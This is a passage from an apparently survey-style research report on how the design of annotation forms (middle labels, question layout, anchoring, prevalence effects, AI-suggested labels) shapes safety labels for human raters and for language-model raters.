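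Numeric scoring can also mix severity with doubt. *SEA-Guard* (2026) has a language model rate items on five options from "Safe" to "Harmful", including in-between ones such as "Safe-Sensitive" for cases where it is uncertain. Each option has a value between 0 and 1. A final score below 0.33 becomes "Safe", one above 0.66 becomes "Harmful", and anything else becomes "Sensitive". If the score is an average over several judgements, a model that chose "Safe" half the time and "Harmful" half the time would score 0.5, the same as a model that was certain the item was moderately sensitive.

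Raters can disagree even when few of them answer "unsure". *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people in the United States all rated. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about each conversation, covering problems such as bias and misinformation. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They then combined each remaining person's answers into one rating per conversation. The rating was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was at least one "unsure" but no "yes", and safe if every answer was "no". Just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

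The 6% depends heavily on this rule. Someone who answered "unsure" fifteen times and "yes" once counts as having found the conversation unsafe, so the figure leaves out some doubt. But 16 questions also give people 16 chances to be unsure. A person who answered "unsure" to one question in 200 at random, and "no" to the rest, would count as unsure on about 8% of conversations. Removing careless raters may also have lowered the figure, if they were the ones most inclined to avoid a decision.

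Under any adjustment, the figure is small compared with the amount of disagreement. The crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert thought the conversation was unsafe and the crowd thought it was safe. Aroyo and colleagues also found plenty of disagreement within the crowd. A team that looked for contested items only among those that raters marked "unsure" would probably miss many.

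### Splitting the middle into "warn" and "review"

He and colleagues went further than narrowing the definition by including two actions between "allow" and "refuse" in the data behind their benchmark, JudiBench. "Review" covers missing context and cases where a rule requires someone to check, while "warn" covers help that the rules permit but that carries a known risk.

The line between "warn" and "review" isn't always obvious. In one example, a user wants to lift a load with a sling. If the photo shows damage, the correct label is "warn". The label is still "warn" if the photo shows only part of the sling and no damage is visible, but with advice to check the whole sling before use. A rater could reasonably have chosen "review" in the second case because information about the rest of the sling was missing.

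Even so, raters told the two middle labels apart well. On the 5,748 items where both raters chose a middle label, they agreed 90.99% of the time, with a kappa of 0.817. Both figures are higher than those for all four labels together (85.51% and 0.755).

It was more common for the raters to disagree about whether an item belonged in the middle at all. The 4,032 disagreements break down as follows:

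| Labels the two raters chose | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and warn | 1,468 | 36.4% |
| Warn and refuse | 986 | 24.5% |
| Allow and review | 697 | 17.3% |
| Warn and review | 518 | 12.8% |
| Review and refuse | 281 | 7.0% |
| Allow and refuse | 82 | 2.0% |

These counts and the number of agreements on each label show how reliable each label was. When one rater chose "allow", the other did too 93% of the time. The figure was 83% for "refuse", 75% for "review" and 67% for "warn". Rare labels tend to do worse on this measure, but raters used "refuse" slightly less often than "warn", so rarity doesn't explain the whole difference.

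Although 98% of the disagreements involve at least one middle label, this does not show that the middle labels caused them. Five of the six possible pairs of different labels contain a middle label, so most disagreements would involve one even if the raters had ignored the items. If they had chosen labels at random with the same frequencies, the share would have been about 72%. The gap between 72% and 98% shows only that two people with the same rules rarely reach opposite conclusions about the same item.

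It is hard to say what the middle labels changed without a comparison group of raters who had only two labels. Both raters chose the same middle label for 5,230 items. With only "allow" and "refuse" available, they might often have disagreed on those items. But many of the 1,468 splits between "allow" and "warn" would probably have disappeared, because both raters would have chosen "allow".

When He and colleagues need a two-way label, they count "warn" with "allow" and "review" with "refuse". This grouping leaves 2,283 disagreements and raises agreement to 92%. It doesn't replace the missing experiment, because raters given only two labels might divide the items differently. The 986 splits between "warn" and "refuse" would also remain with only two labels, because those raters disagreed about whether the rules permitted the help at all.

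### Alternatives to a single middle label

One alternative is to make raters choose a side and then say how sure they are. Ferrao and colleagues combined these steps in a single question with four options. A rater with doubts about the novelist can choose "uncertain safe", which records both the doubt and the side chosen. Satisficers gain less from this format because they still have to pick a side.

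However, a confidence rating records only the rater's doubt. A rater who is sure that the policy has no rule on fiction can't use it to report that gap. People can also misjudge their own accuracy. In the experiment on clear rules and higher pay, annotators mostly found the task easy but still made many mistakes. If confident raters are often wrong, giving their votes more weight could make the labels worse. Some items also really are borderline, so forcing a choice may damage the data, as Wang and Krosnick found it did for some survey questions.

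Designers can also keep the borderline label and ask raters which way they lean. The results from Malhotra and colleagues are discouraging, but their middle options had precise meanings. Wang and Krosnick found a marginally significant improvement from a similar follow-up when the middle option was the vaguer "neither good nor bad". Most borderline safety labels are vague too, so the follow-up may be worth trying.

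The British survey suggests that asking raters why they chose the middle option may be more useful. The form could offer four reasons: "the harm is moderate", "I need more context", "the policy doesn't cover this", or "I don't know enough about the subject". The team doesn't need to ask about reasonable disagreement, because it can look for that by comparing votes.

Asking raters extra questions when they choose "borderline" takes time, and raters who learn that the label leads to more work may stop choosing it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, requires raters to write a justification if they choose "Invalid", "Misaligned" or "Borderline". This discourages them from using "Borderline" to avoid a difficult decision, but it also gives a tired rater a reason to prefer a favourable label. Requiring a reason for every label would remove that incentive but slow down work on the easy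 items.

A team can also ask about context directly, whatever label the rater chooses. He et al. had raters record separately whether the relevant evidence was present and whether there was a risk, with "uncertain" available for both. Raters agreed on the evidence in 91.4% of comparisons (a kappa of 0.818) and on the risk in 84.8% (0.746). So people can report missing information fairly consistently, and somewhat more consistently than they can judge risk.

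The last alternative is a separate button for items a rater cannot judge. Raters for *SEA-SafeguardBench* could mark a text as incomprehensible and skip the remaining questions. Aroyo and colleagues began their form by asking whether the conversation was in English, whether it was comprehensible and whether the rater was familiar with the topic. Either method keeps unreadable items out of the borderline category.

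The survey evidence gives two reasons not to expect too much of such a button. It may appeal most to people who are making little effort, and in the British survey a "don't know" option didn't reduce the number of people who chose the middle when they had no opinion. To limit the first problem, *SafeTutors* instructs crowdworkers to choose "Unsure" only if they still cannot decide after rereading the definition and examples. "Cannot judge" is also less of a loss to an annotation team than "don't know" is to a survey researcher, who has lost that person's opinion. The team can send the item to someone else and can see which raters press the button unusually often.

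Teams can reduce the temptation further by requiring a label even when raters press the button, so that pressing it saves no work. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts labeled each output and could also flag it as ambiguous. A third expert then settled the uncertain cases. A separate label covered actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target but not unsafe, so the experts did not have to use a borderline label for incompetence. Both experts had the flag throughout, so the study can't show whether it improved their labels. With a form like this, a rater could mark the novelist's prompt as "safe" and flag it because the earlier messages are missing. A colleague who can see the whole conversation could then confirm or change the label.

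## Question order, screen layout and anchoring

Raters given the same labels and definitions can produce different data depending on whether the questions appear on one screen or several. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Christoph Kern and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the labels and the classifiers trained on them.

### The same tweets in five layouts

The researchers took 3,000 English-language tweets from an older dataset, deliberately including many on which earlier raters had disagreed. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. All raters read the same definitions and examples, then said whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

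The team then trained BERT on 2,250 of the tweets, using the labels from one layout at a time, and tested every model on the other 750, using labels pooled from all five layouts. The last two columns below give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive items and the share of negative items that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
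|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, "select all that apply" | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

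On the same tweets, the layout with the most hate speech labels had a quarter more than the layout with the fewest. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The model trained on one-screen labels was the worst at recognising offensive language. It came last on each layout's test labels separately, including its own, so the result isn't explained by the fact that four fifths of the pooled test labels came from other layouts. Training on fewer positive labels may have made the model flag too little, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because its AUC, which needs no threshold, was also the lowest (0.846, against 0.857 to 0.866 for the others). For hate speech there was no clear effect, as the one-screen model had the second-lowest balanced accuracy but the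 highest AUC.

Models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. They would have done better if raters in each layout had shared their own consistent idea of what "offensive" means, because a model could have learned that idea. This suggests that the layouts mostly changed how strict or careful raters were, and had less effect on how they understood the words. The layout used to collect the test labels also affected scores. For example, offensive-language models scored below average on one-screen test labels. Two guard models can therefore get different scores partly because their test data was labeled using different layouts.

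The models also disagreed about which tweets to flag. On offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 to 0.75 between the one-screen model and each of the others, and 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. If two models each flag half of the tweets, they disagree on 16% of all tweets at an alpha of 0.68 and on 6% at 0.88.

Kern and colleagues could not tell why the single screen produced fewer labels. One explanation is satisficing: "hate speech" was the first button, and some people may have chosen one label and moved on instead of selecting every label that applied. This fits the figures fairly well, since the offensive label fell by about 7 percentage points compared with the two-screen layouts, while the hate speech label fell by only 1 to 3. Another explanation is that people who see two labels side by side focus on the difference between them, so a tweet that counts as hate speech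 no longer seems merely offensive, which would also reduce double labels. The researchers say they should have included a sixth layout with the buttons in reverse order, which would have shown whether the order mattered.

A safety form that lists harm types under "select all that apply" has the same design as the single screen. A rater who thinks the novelist's prompt is unsafe might tick "violence" and never reach "dangerous substances" further down the list.

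The experiment is strong evidence that layout alone can change labels, because it randomly assigned raters to layouts. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in safety annotation today, because the raters were American crowdworkers, the items were tweets, and BERT is much less capable than the language models behind current guard models.

### Question order and shortcuts

Order had larger effects in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 people label the same 20 tweets. Some of them chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" in a single question. Others first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech, and saw a question about offensive language only if they said no. The rest started with offensive language and saw a question about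 hate speech only if they said yes. *Annotation Sensitivity* gives the percentages for the two labels, and the last column here is what remains:

| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In each of the two-question designs, one answer to the first question let raters skip the second, and raters gave that answer more often than they did with a single question. When "yes, this is hate speech" ended the task, hate speech labels rose by about 5 percentage points. When "no, this isn't offensive" ended it, the share of tweets labeled neither hateful nor offensive rose by about 8 points. Both increases would fit with some raters saving effort, although the order of the questions may also have changed how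 people thought about the tweets.

The two-screen layouts in the later experiment help separate these explanations, because raters there had to answer both questions whatever their first answer was. Without a shortcut, reversing the order changed the share of tweets labeled hate speech by only 1.4 points and the share labeled offensive language by 0.3. The two experiments used different tweets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the shortcut mattered more than the order. Many safety forms have a similar shortcut, because only an "unsafe" label leads to further questions about harm type and severity.

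Raters may also change over the course of a session. They applied each label less often when it was assigned to their second pass through the tweets. The rate was 31.8% against 33.5% for hate speech, and 54.4% against 59.0% for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. In a follow-up study summarised in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), raters became significantly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the effect was small. Boredom or getting used to unpleasant language could cause this. In either case, a team that gives every rater the items in the same order will collect slightly fewer "unsafe" labels on the items at the end.

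### Anchoring on the answer options

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. The answer options themselves can be the anchor. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second.

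People don't keep count of their viewing, so they have to estimate it, and they seem to have relied on the "middle means typical" heuristic.

The same thing could happen with severity labels. Suppose the top level of one scale is "gives complete instructions for a chemical weapon" and the top level of another is "names a poison". Raters would probably judge a reply telling the novelist that laboratories screen blood samples as milder on the first scale than on the second, even if the lower levels had the same names. This is only an inference from surveys. The effect should be weaker if the levels are based on observable features, because raters then have less need to guess what a typical reply looks like.

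### Anchoring on the items just seen

Raters tend to judge an item in contrast to the ones they saw before it. Eckman and colleagues showed some raters relatively mild tweets before a set of moderately hateful ones, and showed others more hateful tweets first. Raters called the moderate tweets hate speech 51% of the time after the mild ones and 33% of the time after the more hateful ones. The researchers presented these results as preliminary, but the 18-percentage-point gap is larger than any difference between the layouts in either experiment.

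A similar change can happen gradually when one kind of item becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

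The effect appeared even when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers told them to be consistent or offered them money for it.

The last of the seven studies is the closest to safety annotation. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. After 96 proposals, some participants saw fewer unethical ones. They then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, while participants who saw a steady mix did not.

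Safety raters often work through batches in which harmful items are becoming rarer, for example when they judge successive versions of a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 replies from an old version include 200 that are clearly harmful and 200 that are borderline. Raters flag all of the first group and 30% of the second, or 260 replies. The new version gives 50 clearly harmful replies and 200 borderline ones. If raters kept the same standard, they would flag 110 replies. If they instead flag 60% of the borderline ones, they flag 170, and the labels miss 40% of the improvement. A developer who trains on those labels also teaches the next classifier a wider definition of "unsafe".

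Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews research suggesting that airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets. The paper's own experiment suggests that this effect depends largely on feedback. In it, 25 people with no medical training judged whether white blood cells were "blasts", abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Half of the cells were blasts at first, and a fifth were later. When participants learned after every answer whether it was right, they became more reluctant to call a cell a blast as blasts became rarer. Without feedback, the change in prevalence made little or no difference. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, but rarity affected them less.

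Lyu and colleagues measured this reluctance with a quantity called the criterion:

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of blasts that a person correctly identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cells that they call blasts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Zero means the person leans towards neither answer, and positive values mean they are reluctant to say "blast". For example, someone who catches 34% of blasts and wrongly flags 8% of normal cells would have a value of about 0.9.

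Participants who started with the feedback part averaged about 0.9 in the part without feedback that followed, even though half of the cells were blasts again when that part began. Only 12 people were in this group, but the result suggests that raters who practise with feedback on mostly safe items may continue to miss harmful ones after the real work starts.

According to Lyu and colleagues, the tendency to miss rare targets is more consistent across studies than the widening that Levari and colleagues found. Widening seems reliable when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard, as with the colour blue. Among studies that asked people whether two photographs showed the same face, a question with a definite answer, some found widening and one found no significant change.

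Safety projects could have either problem. Raters with a vague definition of harm and no feedback resemble the mock ethics board, and might call the novelist's prompt unsafe after a long run of recipes and homework questions. Raters who receive constant corrections, or who know that harmful prompts are rare, may instead start to miss them.

### Anchoring on a pre-filled answer

Some teams have a language model suggest a label and ask people to correct it, as Ding and colleagues did when they sorted safety items into five levels of severity. Most experiments on how people respond to such suggestions concern other kinds of judgement.

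Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers tag 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The 20 possible tags covered themes such as mistrust and the influence of family. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as buttons already highlighted.

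The crowd's tags matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when raters couldn't see them and 81 to 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The tag for people who based their decision on data was applied to 4 quotes in the control group and 19 in the group that saw plain text suggestions. Raters took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Raters were more confident with suggestions, but they did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

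The experiment shows a problem with testing a model against labels it helped people choose. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 of 0.47 against the control group's tags and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. A guard model that suggests labels for its own test set would probably get a similar boost. The experiment can't show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, because the tags are subjective.

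To count mistakes, a researcher needs a task with known answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They told 2,784 people that an AI had read a figure from each table and asked whether the figure was correct. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. These are the results for different kinds of error:

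| Planted error | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented figure, such as two confused digits | 82% | 18% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% | about 23% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% | 69% |

Errors in safety labels mostly resemble the last row. To see that "unsafe" is wrong for the novelist's prompt, a rater has to apply a rule about what the policy permits, because comparing the label with the text isn't enough. The 69% probably overstates the effect of the suggestion, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and many people might have misapplied the definitions anyway. The results for one table support this doubt. Its suggestion was correct, but recognising that required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people handled it correctly. The rest rejected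 the suggestion, so too much deference doesn't explain their errors.

The experiment also required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than people who only had to click "incorrect". They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so people apparently did not form a lasting opinion of the AI from a few early examples. Their existing attitudes mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

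Whether people accept an error can also depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The page showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was clear. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and half read that an AI had.

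When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues used a regression to estimate the increase at 22%, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When 5 was too generous, the source of the suggestion made no significant difference. If safety raters behave in the same way, they will be less likely to correct a wrong "unsafe" label from a model than one from a colleague, and the resulting labels will encourage over-refusal. Grading is quite different from safety annotation, though, and the difference between AI and human suggestions was smaller than the error that remained with either. Even with a colleague's suggestion, almost half of the original three-point error remained on average.

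A hiring study found stronger deference. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people choosing between job candidates showed little bias on their own but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations around 90% of the time.

However, in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The weak response to predictions is compatible with anchoring, since a suggestion can shift a person's answer by less than it should. The drop in effort is probably the larger concern for a safety team, because if a model were confident but wrong about fiction, raters would think less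 about the prompts on which it needs correction.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Designers can randomise the order of the options so that no label always benefits from coming first. Raters still favour the first option, but randomising spreads that advantage across the labels, which helps the dataset as a whole but leaves some individual items with arbitrary labels. Moving the buttons with every item slows raters down and causes slips, so it is safer to give each rater one fixed order. Severity levels only make sense in sequence, but half of the raters can see them from mild to severe and the other half from severe to mild.

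Separate questions prevent raters from stopping after the first label that fits, but they require more clicks and tire raters more. A scheme with 84 harm types, like the one in *Beyond Binary Labels*, can't have a screen for each. A team could ask separately about a few broad groups of harm and show the detailed types only within the relevant group, but raters could then finish faster by answering "no" unless that answer also led to a further question.

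It isn't clear that separate questions give more accurate labels, because nobody knows the true share of offensive tweets in the experiment by Kern and colleagues. They recommend varying the layout within a project so that the data doesn't depend on a single design. The team has to build several forms and record which one each rater used. Otherwise, differences between layouts will look like disagreement between raters.

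Mixing mild and severe items reduces the influence of recently seen items on a rater's judgments. Shuffling the items separately for each rater takes almost no effort and spreads the effects of fatigue over all the items. Shuffling doesn't help when harmful items become rarer from one batch to the next. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, the groups that saw a constant mix kept their standards, which suggests adding known harmful items to keep the mix constant. This can add a lot of work. If the harmful share of a 1,000-item batch has dropped from 20% to 5%, the team needs about 188 extra harmful items to restore it. That is 19% more items to rate, all of them unpleasant to read, and the team has to leave them out when it reports how often the chatbot misbehaves.

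Fixed reference examples are another way to keep raters' standards steady. The form could show the same two replies about poisons beside every item, one just below the line for "unsafe" and one just above it, so that raters compare each new reply with those instead of the replies they just saw. The less consistent results for tasks with clear standards give some reason to expect this to work, and instructions to "be consistent" have failed, which suggests that telling raters to keep their standards steady isn't enough. But examples don't remove every effect of the form. Kern and colleagues gave all their raters the same examples in the tutorial, and the layouts still produced different labels. Examples can also become anchors themselves if raters judge a reply by how much it looks like the example and overlook a different kind of danger.

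The simplest way to protect raters from anchoring on pre-filled answers is to hide the suggestion until they have chosen a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on identifying characteristics of speakers from text, describes this procedure. The model was still useful as a check, catching examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" for the label "vegetarian". The project did not compare this order with showing the suggestion first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

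The main drawback is that people have to label every item from scratch, so the team loses the saving that suggestions offer. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that this saving may be small when the judgements are difficult. A team can also limit the second look to items where the rater and the model disagree. For projects that do show suggestions first, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each suggestion is right and a second group correct the wrong ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person who rejects it.

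Raters who label an item before seeing the model's label may still defer to the model when the two labels differ. If the team stores both the first label and the revised one, it can check a sample to see how often raters corrected a mistake after seeing the model's label and how often they abandoned a correct answer.

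## When language models assign the labels

For much of today's safety data, a language model chooses the label and no person checks it. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, and people had labelled only some of them. For the rest, the team wrote annotation instructions, ran several Qwen models on each item, and combined their answers by voting, using a small set of human-labelled items as a reference. These labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation data.

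An F1 of 0.9 still leaves many errors at this scale. If a dataset has one million items, half of them unsafe, and precision and recall are both 0.9, 100,000 labels are wrong. F1 also doesn't show where the errors are. They might be scattered at random or concentrated in prompts like the novelist's, and a small validation set contains very few of those.

A model doesn't get tired, and if each item goes into a separate request, earlier items can't shift its standard. But the form still affects its answers, often differently from how it affects people's.

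### Option order and the words "yes" and "no"

People who read a list of options tend to favour the first one. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on survey questions and found that all nine favoured the last option. *QSTN* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option was at the end of the list rather than the start. Larger models gave steadier answers.

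Newer models lean in different directions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while Claude models with a sizable lean favoured the last. Replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels could reverse the direction of a model's lean.

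Huang mainly wanted to know why models contradict themselves when a question is reversed. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the novelist's prompt is safe and when asked whether it is unsafe. The model might be biased toward the word "no", toward its position in the list of answers, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes using moral dilemmas, by asking whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, swapping the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

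With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to favour a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and the answer's position for 21. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly consistent on the same test, with a gap of 8 points that could be chance. But when the answers were labelled with neutral letters, it was 42 points more likely to favour a course of action if that meant agreeing with what the question proposed, whichever letter stood for agreement. Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal this bias. All 23 configurations showed at least one of these effects.

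Luna's bias resembles the human tendency to agree with any statement, while Sonnet's bias towards "no" is closer to the opposite. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rewording questions into a yes/no format changed models' answers across tasks and languages. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the models in Braun's study tended to answer "no" in English. In its own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". A safety team therefore can't assume that advice written for human respondents will correct its model's bias in the right direction.

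Models' labels also depend on what "no" means. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judging the sentiment of texts gave more negative labels than people did, but this bias reversed when "no" meant "positive". Similarly, a safety annotation form could produce fewer unsafe labels if "no" means "safe" than if it means "unsafe".

Huang tested a remedy in which the model states its decision in free text and another model turns it into a label. Two of these labeling models, from different model families, agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. A team could also ask every question in both directions and average the answers, which would annoy human raters but costs little with a model. The effects may be smaller in safety annotation, because the dilemmas tested came without a policy to apply.

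### Scale length and definitions

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and drops if one set is consistently higher, even when the rankings match. The students' average scores agreed best with the models' on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by the 0–100 scale (0.840) and the 0–10 scale (0.805).

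This differs from the pattern in surveys, where reliability tends to rise with the number of points and then level off. But the students and models could all give fractional scores, so the 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as the other scales did. The experiment tested the range of the scale and doesn't show how many severity levels a model can tell apart.

Reports conflict on whether models avoid the ends of a scale, as some people do. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models did. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores clustered near the top. Either pattern could leave some levels of a severity scale almost empty. The 2025 paper also found that when a model scored the same response repeatedly, at least one score in five differed from its most common score for that response.

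Definitions affect models' ratings in much the same way as people's, but more strongly. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) varied the definition of bias that people and models used to rate news articles. On gender bias, ratings by GPT-4o and Claude shifted about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far as people's. For three of the four kinds of bias in the study, articles near the middle of the scale moved more than those at the ends, for both people and models. How carefully a definition is written may therefore matter even more with model raters, particularly for borderline items.

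### Borderline labels and abstention

Models can use a middle label far too often. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" as options. The models chose one of these two between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three models overused the neutral label for tweets about abortion under all four prompts tested, though this result covers only one topic and 280 tweets. People also choose a middle position more often when a form offers one, though some of the models' rates are extreme.

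A label that means "I don't know enough to judge" can have the opposite problem. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine models judge whether answers to medical questions were correct. Raters could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise. These are some of the abstention rates, with the questions grouped by how difficult the physicians found them:

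| Rater | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall. The other two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, abstained more, but their abstention rates varied far less with difficulty than the physicians' did. These two models also agreed least with the physicians.

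Although Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, it agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the other nine (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709). But it didn't flag any of the answers it misjudged. If models behave similarly when rating safety, one that doesn't recognise the name of a poison will still label the novelist's prompt "safe" or "unsafe". An unused "cannot judge" button is therefore not evidence that the model understood every item.

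### When both labels are defensible

A rater can also understand an item and still find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice, where a rater picks one label, with a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable label.

Suppose ten people judge the novelist's prompt. Four accept only "safe", two accept only "unsafe", and four accept either. If the last four choose "safe" when forced to pick one label, 20% of the forced choices are "unsafe". If everyone marks all the labels they find reasonable, 60% mark "unsafe". Now suppose a model produces the same mix of response sets over repeated runs, but picks "unsafe" whenever either label would do. Its forced choices are 60% "unsafe", so it looks much stricter than the people even though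 its response sets match theirs. Another model might mark only "safe" as reasonable in 80% of runs and only "unsafe" in the rest. Its forced choices would match the people's exactly, but its response sets would not show that four of the ten people accept either label.

A developer who uses forced choices to compare models with people can therefore pick the wrong model. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The model they selected with the usual comparison performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for indeterminacy. They assume the human data contains only forced choices, so they have to estimate how many people would have accepted both labels.

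The remedy for a two-label scheme is to add a "maybe" label that raters choose whenever both labels are reasonable. This label is narrower than most borderline labels because it doesn't cover cases of moderate harm or cases where the rater lacks knowledge. It also lets a single rater report that an item is open to reasonable disagreement, which a team otherwise has to infer from split votes.

A scheme with k labels has 2^k − 1 possible response sets, which is 3 for two labels but 15 for the four actions "allow", "warn", "review" and "refuse". Tick boxes are more practical for larger schemes, although human raters may stop at the first reasonable label, as some may have done in the "select all that apply" layout that Kern and colleagues tested.

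### Which disagreements a better scheme can reduce

Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. Every pair, including pairs from the same model family, disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items. The researchers identify three causes of disagreement: operational failure (misreading the task), policy ambiguity and value pluralism.

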